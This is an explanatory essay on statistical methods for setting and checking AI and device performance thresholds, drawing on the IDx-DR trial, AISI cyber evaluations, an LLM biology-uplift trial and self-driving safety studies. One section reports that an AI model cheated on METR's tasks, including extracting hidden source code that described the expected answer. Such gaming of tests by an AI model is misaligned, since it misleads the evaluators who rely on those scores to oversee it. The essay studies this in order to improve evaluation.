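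Weighing benefit against harm includes considering what would happen without the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, did this for IDx-DR in a decision summary that Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The main benefit was earlier detection, which could prevent loss of sight. The main harm was a missed case, but the disease progresses slowly and later screenings could still find it. A false alarm would send a patient to an eye examination that the standard of care already recommends every year. FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. However, it did not measure them on a common scale, so its reasoning supports authorising the device but does not show why the threshold should be 85% rather than 80%.

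### Deriving a limit from benefit and harm

To get a number, evaluators have to measure benefit and harm in the same unit. Let a success be worth *b*, let a failure cost *c*, and let *p* be the probability of failure. If not deploying the system is worth zero, the average value of one use is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* = *b* − *p*(*b* + *c*).

If each success brings a gain of *b* and each failure a loss of *c*, the expected gain per use is positive when the failure rate *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 199, the limit is 1/200, or 0.5%. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a thousand uses bring an average of 996 successes and 4 failures, for a net gain of 996 − 796 = 200. At 0.6%, they bring an average of 994 successes and 6 failures, for a net loss of 200.

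The formula also gives the ratio of harm to benefit that an existing threshold implies. A 1% limit is the break-even point if a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good. For a 15% limit, the ratio is about 5.7. An airport manager who thinks missing a drone does far more than 99 times as much harm as catching one does good should therefore want a limit below 1%.

If the alternative to deployment has a value *v* per use, the limit becomes (*b* − *v*)/(*b* + *c*). An existing system worth 0.5 per use would halve the limit in the example, to 0.25%. If carrying on as before does harm, *v* is negative and the limit rises.

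The harm from a failure, *c*, is usually the least certain quantity. If *c* could be anything from 99 to 999, the limit could be anything from 1% to 0.1%. Using the mean of *c* in the formula gives the best result on average, because the value of a use falls linearly as *c* rises. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *c* is 49 and a 10% chance that it is 1,549. The mean is again 199, so the limit is 0.5%. Using the most likely value of *c* would set the limit at 2%, four times too high. Averaging the limits for the two values gives 1.8%, which is nearly as far off.

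An unlikely but very harmful failure can therefore determine the threshold. If nobody knows how bad the worst failures would be, any estimate of the mean of *c* is little more than a guess, and a limit based on tolerated risk may be easier to defend. Sometimes failures are more likely in the situations where they do the most harm. For example, a detector might miss more drones when many aircraft are taking off, and the evaluators would need a separate limit for busy periods.

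The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. For example, an airport saves money by keeping its runway open, while the passengers bear most of the risk of a collision. The formula also gives only the break-even point, where deployment is no better than the alternative, so a sensible threshold is stricter.

### The IDx-DR trial

Evaluators also have to write down how they will measure performance, on which cases, in what conditions and in how many trials. They need rules for scoring, invalid runs and what follows from each outcome. The 2017 trial of IDx-DR fixed most of this in advance. The system checks photographs of the retina for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor reviewing the images. Its developer, IDx, funded the trial, and FDA advised on the endpoints, design and statistical tests. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people between January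 and July 2017.

| What to write down | What the IDx-DR trial used |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears |
| Cases | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Conditions | Primary care clinics, one model of camera, and clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before their four hours of training |
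| Number of trials | At least 149 people with the disease and 682 without it |
| Scoring rule | The majority view of three expert readers, who worked from wider photographs taken by certified photographers |
| Invalid runs | Three attempts at usable images, then eye drops and three more; the main analysis left out people without a valid result from both the software and the readers |
| Consequence | The trial succeeds only if both sensitivity and specificity pass their statistical tests |

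A separate company locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final. The expert readers could not see the software's answers. The conditions mattered a great deal, since an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset.

In the trial, IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 people without it (89.5%). The planned statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that both exceeded their endpoints, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. These endpoints appear as "performance thresholds" in Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary.

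However, the statistical test used lower figures. Its null hypotheses, the assumptions the trial had to rule out, were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which helped determine how many patients the trial needed. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, which is entirely above 75% but not entirely above 85%. The interval for specificity was 88.3% to 92.7%, which is entirely above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

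The IDx-DR trial gave good evidence that the software finds more than 75% of cases, and weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%. Under the rule in *RISED*, the software would have failed at 85%, because the lower end of its interval is below that figure. The protocol contained both sets of figures, so nothing suggests that anyone moved the threshold afterwards. But a plan has to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach the threshold, because "a threshold of 85%" could mean either.

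The difference would have mattered if the results had been slightly worse. Forty people had no completed expert reading, so Abràmoff and colleagues calculated what would happen if all of those readings had contradicted the software. Sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). They note that this still rules out the null hypothesis, although the whole interval is below 85%.

The software gave no result for another 33 people who had an expert reading, because it rated their images as too poor. Ten of them had the disease. If the plan had counted these ten as missed, raw sensitivity would have been 173 out of 208, or 83.2%. If it had counted them as flagged, on the grounds that a clinic should refer anyone it cannot screen, sensitivity would have been 88.0%. In its warnings for the device, FDA tells clinics to retest or refer such patients, which is a good argument for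 not counting them as missed.

### FDA practice since IDx-DR

When FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it also set rules for later devices of the same type. Developers must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, test in the anticipated conditions of use, and measure how results vary between users and cameras, but the rules set no minimum score. In 2022, AEYE-DS, a competing product for the same disease, had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. Its threshold was lower than IDx-DR's for sensitivity and higher for specificity. AEYE-DS scored about 93% and 91%, enough to meet either product's thresholds. Thresholds may vary partly because they do not depend on medical need alone. According to the IDx-DR summary, that product's thresholds were based on regulatory requirements and the number of patients the developer expected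 to enrol.

In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA recommends that the labelling of an AI device state the pre-specified performance criteria for its validation study and give results for important subgroups. Developers should keep test data separate from development and, in general, collect them at different sites. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers should also describe how uncertain the reference standard is, since even expert readers disagree, and how they will handle unclear or missing results from it. The guidance is still a draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

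A developer can also agree on thresholds for versions that don't exist yet. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the developer can then make them without a new submission. These plans include performance requirements for the changed device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

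FDA has not settled on a method for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). According to Digital Health Insights, FDA wrote that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. FDA is considering a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

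A threshold can be based on what a competent human achieves, but this approach has a weakness that comparisons of single scores do not have. A medical examination covers only a sample of what a doctor must know. Examiners trust the result because, in their long experience, people who answer those questions well can usually handle related ones. Nobody has comparable experience with a new language model, which may pass the same examination and then make a mistake that no doctor would make.

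### Three scores for one model

IDx-DR could give only three answers, so scoring it was fairly simple. An AI agent that writes software is harder to score because it can produce a correct result in a way the testers never intended. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

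METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. For example, if a model solves four tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding attempts also removed all of METR's data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, and the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

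Suppose a company had set a hazard ceiling of 50 hours. Under METR's standard rule, the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the model would have passed. Under either of the other rules, the estimate would have been above the ceiling. Anyone allowed to choose the rule after the test could therefore have decided whether the model passed.

The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who needs working software can reasonably count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests without working is useless. For a hazard ceiling, the same rule may make the model look less capable than it is, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. If the plan allows it, the testers could instead fix the loophole and repeat the run. They would also have to keep the instructions the same, because METR believes their exact wording can affect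 how often a model cheats.

METR had a standard scoring rule, so it could not be accused of choosing the 11.3-hour figure to suit anyone. But it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Fixing a scoring rule in advance does not make a test reliable if the model has found a way around it. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

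### Averages and subgroups

A system's average error rate depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose a drone detector misses 0.5% of drones in clear weather and 5% in fog. If a tenth of the test flights take place in fog, the detector misses 0.95% overall and meets the 1% limit. If half of them do, it misses 2.75% and fails. The plan therefore needs to fix the mix of cases as well as their total number. The IDx-DR trial deliberately changed its mix by recruiting more people with high blood sugar, so its plan included a correction to specificity.

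Requiring every subgroup to reach the threshold would expose the problem in fog, but it makes false rejection more likely. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck in each of ten independent subgroups, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Checking only whether subgroups differ significantly makes false acceptance more likely, because small groups rarely show a significant difference even when one exists. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people in the main analysis were Asian. IDx-DR caught 16 of 19 people (84%) with swelling at the centre of the retina, but the interval, from 60% to 97%, is too wide to show whether the software does worse in such cases.

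One compromise is to name a few subgroups in advance, choosing those in which a failure would do the most harm, and set a separate threshold for each. Under the formula above, the more harm a failure does, the lower the limit on failures. Separate thresholds would have favored the software in the IDx-DR trial. Judging by the photographs, only one of the 25 people it missed had disease that threatened their sight, and it caught the other 37 people in that group. The average made the software's misses look more harmful than they probably were.

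A subgroup can also drop out of the average because its members produce invalid runs. In the main analysis, 10% of people had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 48% of those left out. The published sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of how well the software works for people with cataracts, many of whom are elderly. The trial's report gives these numbers, so a clinic with many such patients can take them into account.

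### Changing a threshold after testing has begun

A change to the plan is easiest to defend if the plan provided for it. The IDx-DR protocol allowed the statistician to start recruiting higher-risk patients partway through if too few participants had the disease. The statistician made this decision without seeing the software's answers or the expert readings, so it could not depend on how well the software was doing.

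Unforeseen changes can be legitimate too. A camera may go out of production, or the evaluators may discover that their definition of a missed drone is ambiguous. The main concern is whether the people making the change know the results. They should also record the change. Cook's (2019) statistical plan for an eye trial has a table for changes between versions and requires the final report to describe and justify any substantive deviation.

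Dates alone are weak evidence that investigators fixed a threshold before anyone knew the results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a trial of a successor to IDx-DR that enrolled its first participants on 3 March 2023, but its investigators didn't register the protocol and endpoints until 29 March. The FDA had advised on the endpoints, and the delay is harmless if no one had seen any results by then, but a reader can't tell that from the registration date. Keeping the results with an outside company, as the IDx-DR trial did, gives better protection than registering early.

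New information about the cost of a failure is another good reason to change a threshold, provided it comes from outside the test. Suppose that halfway through the airport's trial, engineers elsewhere publish experiments showing that small drones do twice as much damage to jet engines as previously thought. If this doubles *c* from 99 to 198, the break-even limit falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The airport should tighten its threshold even though the manufacturer agreed to the old one, and someone who has not seen the trial results should calculate the new one. If everyone involved already knows the results, the evaluators can report the outcome under both limits, starting with the original.

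## How many trials does it take to show that a system meets a threshold?

Suppose the airport's test crew flies 100 approaches and the detector catches every drone. The contract allows it to miss at most 1%, and 100 approaches are too few to show that it meets that limit, because a detector that misses 2% of drones would still catch 100 in a row 13% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 approaches without a miss.

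### Where the 299 comes from

Let *p* be the detector's true miss rate, and assume that the flights are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The detector then catches *n* drones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluators want a detector at the limit to pass with a probability of at most *α*, the risk of false acceptance they will tolerate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*.

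Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *α* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the airport needs 299 flights.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A limit of 1% needs about 300 trials and a limit of 0.1% about 3,000. Conversely, after 60 trials without a failure, evaluators can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/60, or 5%. The number of trials also depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence the airport would need 459 flights. It would need only 161 if it accepted the 20% risk of false acceptance that was common in US weapons testing.

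If the airport allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss in *n* flights to the probability of none, and the total must still be at most 5%. That requires 473 flights, or 628 if the airport allows two misses.

In the airport's earlier trial of 600 flights, the manufacturer's colleague wanted to allow the detector more time, which would have reduced the misses from 12 to 5. Five misses in 600 is 0.83%, below the 1% limit, but that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. To show that the true rate was below the limit, the airport could have allowed only one miss in 600 flights. If the contract required only a measured rate below 1%, a detector with a true miss rate of 1.5% would pass a trial of that size about 11% of the time.

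As with the significance tests of weapons, a pass at 95% confidence does not mean the detector is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how many of the submitted detectors are bad. Suppose the airport tests detectors from 100 manufacturers at 95% confidence. Of these, 90 miss 1% of drones, which is just too many, and 10 miss 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the 90 will pass, along with about seven of the 10, so nearly four in ten of the approved detectors will be inadequate.

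### The chance that a good detector fails

A detector that misses 0.5% of drones, half the contract's 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. One that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. The table shows how often detectors of different quality would pass four versions of the test. In each version, a detector that misses 1% of drones would be wrongly accepted about 5% of the time.

| Test | Misses 2% | Misses 1% | Misses 0.5% | Misses 0.1% |
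|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 flights, no misses allowed | 0.2% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 flights, at most 1 miss | under 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 flights, at most 2 misses | under 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 2,550 flights, at most 17 misses | under 0.1% | 5% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Each row gives four points on an operating characteristic curve, a graph of the probability of passing against the true failure rate. A perfect test would pass every detector with a miss rate below 1% and fail every detector above it, so its curve would drop vertically at 1%. The curve for 299 flights falls gradually, from 100% for a flawless detector to 50% at a miss rate of 0.23%. A manufacturer who wants an even chance of passing therefore has to build a detector that misses about a quarter as often as the contract allows.

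More flights make the curve steeper. If the crew can fly 20 approaches a day, the shortest test takes 15 days and the longest 128. The airport gains little from the extra 113 days if it has several bidders and one of them sells a detector that misses 0.1%. If the only detector on the market misses 0.5%, it will probably fail the short test and the airport will be left without a detector. The airport's managers could also keep the test short by tolerating a higher risk of false acceptance.

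Evaluators of language models face the same choice. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises them to choose the number of test items and trials by balancing statistical power against budget. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. But no budget is large enough to solve the problem for systems very close to the limit. A detector that misses 0.99% meets the requirement but will fail any of the four tests nearly every time.

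### Second attempts and early looks

A manufacturer whose detector has failed will usually ask for another try. If the detector is at the limit and each test has a 5% risk of false acceptance, three independent tries give it a 1 − 0.95³ chance, or about 14%, of passing at least once. Three tries also raise the chance of passing from 22% to 53% for the detector that misses 0.5%, so retests seem fair. An airport can allow them if it plans for them. With three attempts of 408 flights each, and no misses allowed in an attempt, the total risk of false acceptance stays below 5%.

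If nobody has changed the detector between attempts, the evaluators should count all the flights together. Two misses in the first 299 flights and none in the next 299 make two misses in 598, which is too many to pass. If the manufacturer has repaired the fault, the evaluators can leave out the earlier flights because they tested a different system. But the repair has to be real, because otherwise the manufacturer can get another 5% chance of passing by luck just by changing a version number.

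Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose the crew plans 299 flights, sees one miss, and continues to 473 because the longer test allows one. Each test on its own has a 5% risk of false acceptance, but accepting the detector if it passes either one raises the risk to about 7.6%.

In a sequential test, evaluators can check the results after every flight without increasing the risk of a wrong decision. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. The airport would choose two miss rates, say 1% for a bad detector and 0.5% for a good one, and keep a running ratio of the probability of the results with the bad detector to their probability with the good one. The ratio starts at 1. A miss is twice as probable with the bad detector, so every miss doubles the ratio. Every detection multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, which lowers it by about half a per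 cent. The detector passes if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056, and fails if it rises to 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

These limits allow a pass only when the results so far are at most 0.056 times as probable with the bad detector as with the good one. Adding up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a pass, however long they are, shows that the bad detector's chance of passing is also at most 0.056 times the good detector's. If the good detector passes 90% of the time, the bad one passes at most 5% of the time.

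The detector could pass after 574 flights without a miss, and each miss would add about 139 flights. Four misses in the first 107 flights would fail the detector and end the test. On average, this test takes somewhat over 1,500 flights for a detector that misses 0.5% and somewhat over 1,000 for one that misses 1%, compared with 2,550 for the fixed test with the same error rates. However, its end date is uncertain, which makes booking a test range awkward. A simpler arrangement is to check the results at three planned points, allowing false acceptance risks of 1%, 1.5% and 2.5%, for a total of 5%.

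### Ten runs of a simulated cyberattack

Evaluators of AI models often highlight results from far fewer trials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

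The success rate appears to have doubled, but the exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the true rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would be equally rare. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version.

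There is other evidence that the newer version is better. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the older one had never completed. AISI also records how many steps a model completes, which gives more information than success or failure alone. The older version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and the next best model at the time averaged 16. However, evaluators can't treat the 32 steps as 32 trials, because a model that gets stuck on step 12 can't attempt the later ones.

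Reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much a single run can matter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model succeeded in 2 out of 10 attempts and described it as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. AISI later reported 3 out of 10, the same as the older Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 10 attempts is about 3% to 56%, so neither count could show whether the two models were equally good at this attack.

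Whether ten runs are enough depends on the threshold. If a company's hazard ceiling is that a model must never complete the attack, one success shows that the model exceeds it. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that the model meets it, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and an attacker can keep trying. If the ceiling is a 50% success rate, neither 3 nor 6 successes in ten runs would be enough to show whether the model is above or below it.

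Fewer runs are enough when the result is more extreme. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation that both models solved in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. The lower ends of the exact intervals are about 74% and 72%, both well above 50%. But a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and more runs with the same error would only have given a more precise estimate of performance under the wrong conditions. Computing costs need not rule out larger samples. At the median of $168 that Mathur reports for a successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra, 299 runs would cost about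 $50,000.

### More runs or more cases?

All 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same network. They are good evidence of how reliably it can defeat Zero Energy, but they count as only one case as evidence about company networks in general. The formula that gives 299 trials assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated runs of one task rarely meet that assumption, because they share whatever makes the task easy or hard.

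The airport would have this problem if its crew flew 30 different routes ten times each. Suppose the detector catches all 300 drones. If each flight's outcome depended only on luck, this would show a miss rate below 1%. If it depended entirely on the route, because the detector always catches drones on some routes and always misses them on others, the crew would have tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 9.5%.

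Most situations lie between the two. With *k* routes flown *m* times each, and a correlation of *ρ* between flights on the same route, the effective number of trials is roughly

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

For 30 routes flown ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between flights on the same route, the effective number of trials is 300/5.5, or about 55. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.5%. Flying each route a hundred times would barely help, because the effective number of trials could not rise above 60.

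Like METR, AISI estimates models' time horizons, in its case for cyber tasks, and it allows for this problem in its uncertainty ranges. It resamples its results 1,000 times, drawing both tasks and runs at random, and recalculates the estimate each time, so the range of estimates reflects the limited number of tasks. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If the six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, this result would still be compatible with a model that can solve only 54% of such tasks, however often AISI repeated them.

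New cases take more work than new runs because somebody has to design each one. Repeating runs also helps distinguish a detector that always misses drones on one route from one that occasionally misses them anywhere. But for a claim about drones in general, the airport should usually use its next day of flying to test new routes. According to the International Network's guide, test items should also vary because similar items can share peculiarities that distort the result.

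A designed experiment spreads the trials over the conditions systematically. The airport might vary the light (day or night), the weather (clear, rain or fog), the size of the drone (small or large) and the birds (few or many). That makes 24 combinations, with about 12 flights in each. About half the flights take place at night and about half involve small drones, so the airport can estimate the effects of darkness and size from the same 299 flights. It can also find out whether small drones are especially hard to see at night. If the crew changed one condition at a time, starting from a large drone on a clear day, it would never fly a small drone in the dark.

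When there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, evaluators can test a carefully chosen fraction. Eight conditions with two settings each have 256 combinations, but 16 of them are enough to estimate the separate effect of each condition. However, evaluators who test only those 16 can't tell some joint effects apart. If fog and darkness are harmless alone but together stop the detector from working, evaluators may attribute the failure to a different pair of conditions.

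Spreading test flights evenly across conditions also changes what a pass means, because the 299-flight rule assumes that the test has the same mix of conditions as real traffic. Suppose one of the 24 combinations accounts for a fifth of all real drone flights, and the detector misses 22% of drones in that combination and none elsewhere, for an overall miss rate of 4.4%. With only 12 test flights in that combination, the detector would still complete the whole test without a miss about 5% of the time. The airport can fly more often in common conditions, but it will then learn less about rare ones. Alternatively, it can run one set of flights to find weaknesses and another to check the threshold. Neither calculation applies to a red team's failed attack, because the attacker chooses cases for their chance of success instead of sampling them.

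### When a trial finds no significant difference

Hazard ceilings often concern how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous, and evaluators can measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

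The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models gave no dangerous help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

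The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

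Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and a larger share got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the investigators tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it still fits a modest benefit better than no benefit.

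If a company could clear a model whenever a trial found no significant difference, it would have the best chance with a very small trial, because a trial with ten people in each group would almost never find one. An equivalence margin reverses this incentive. Before the trial, evaluators choose the largest effect they would treat as negligible, and they clear the model only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A small trial produces a wide interval, which is less likely to fit. For a hazard, only the upper end of the interval has to fall within the margin, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a concern.

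A margin of 1.5 means that the model must not raise the success rate by more than half. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial would not have met that margin, or even a margin of 2, because the upper end of the interval for the ratio is 2.62. Evaluators can also express the margin as a difference in percentage points. By a standard approximation, the upper end of the interval for the difference is about 7 points, so the same results would have met a margin of 10 points. Evaluators therefore have to choose the margin's scale as well as its size in advance. A rise from 0.1% to 5% would be within the 10-point margin even though it makes success 50 times as likely, and for a pathogen that could spread, the additional successes might be all that matters.

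Showing that an effect is small usually takes more people than finding a large one. If the models made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, a trial would need about 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling with 95% confidence. Ruling out an increase of half would take almost 1,500 per group, about twenty times as many people in total as the 153 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial used a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, so one twenty times as large is hardly practical. Evaluators could choose easier tasks that more people complete, or measure progress through the steps, but they would then have to argue that these outcomes predict the one they care about. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to look for an improvement, did not set an equivalence margin, and warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

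### Failures too rare to count

For the most serious failures, even thousands of trials are too few. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

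Those figures are for showing that the cars meet the threshold. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even further because deaths would be rarer. Less serious outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

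The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same throughout. On a mailing list about system safety, Derek Jones called the study's assumptions simplistic. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the study was straightforward statistical inference and identified this assumption of "invariance". Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes him as adding that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. The developer is worse off without the invariance assumption. The fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month, so a developer who updates the software monthly will never reach 275 million miles with one version. Miles driven with older versions may still count as evidence, but only if the developer can argue that the update did no harm.

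Aviation engineers had met this limit long before. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates demanded of life-critical software. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 34 years with ten thousand copies running continuously. They also argued that developers cannot avoid this by running two independently written programs and relying on one to work when the other fails. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that showing the failures are independent takes as much testing as the developers had hoped to save.

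Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a rational person should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the person initially knows nothing about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the person would need to have seen it run for 99,000 hours without a failure.

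Anyone who wants to claim more needs evidence from outside the test, such as a mathematical proof about part of the software or the record of an earlier product. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the test results, but they normally require a prior, a full description of how probable each failure rate was before the test, which few people can honestly give. Conservative Bayesian methods require much less. An assessor might state only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value *ε*. The method then uses whichever prior leads to the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

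If the requirement is a failure rate of at most *p*, the least favourable prior puts all the probability of a good system at exactly *ε* and all the probability of a bad one just above *p*, where it is hardest to detect. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor can be confident that the system meets the requirement with a probability of at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

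Suppose an assessor of self-driving cars is 90% sure, before any driving, that they cause at most a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. To become 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million. If the outside evidence supports only the claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, no amount of driving without a death raises the guaranteed confidence, because in the worst case the cars' death rate is so close to the human rate that the driving record can't show whether it is just above or just below.

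The method uses conservative assumptions for what the assessor leaves open, but it depends on the assessor's initial 90% being justified. If that judgement is wrong and the cars are only as safe as human drivers, they still have a 44% chance of covering 76 million miles without a death. Over 275 million miles, the chance would be 5%. Most of the protection against false acceptance now comes from the initial judgement rather than the test, so an assessor has to be able to defend the 90% with evidence that others can check.

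## What does open-ended adversarial testing add, and how should its findings count?

A random sample of test flights will almost never reveal a weakness that affects one drone flight in 100,000. The airport's 299 flights would have a 0.3% chance of including an affected flight. An experienced pilot who is free to look for weaknesses might find it in an afternoon, because he can keep varying whatever nearly caused a failure last time.

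However, the airport could not infer from his success how common the weakness is. If he gets past the detector on 10 of 40 flights, the detector does not necessarily miss 25% of drones, because he chose those flights thinking they would succeed. A less imaginative pilot might not have got past it at all. Free play can prove that a failure exists, but a controlled test is needed to estimate how often a system fails under stated conditions.

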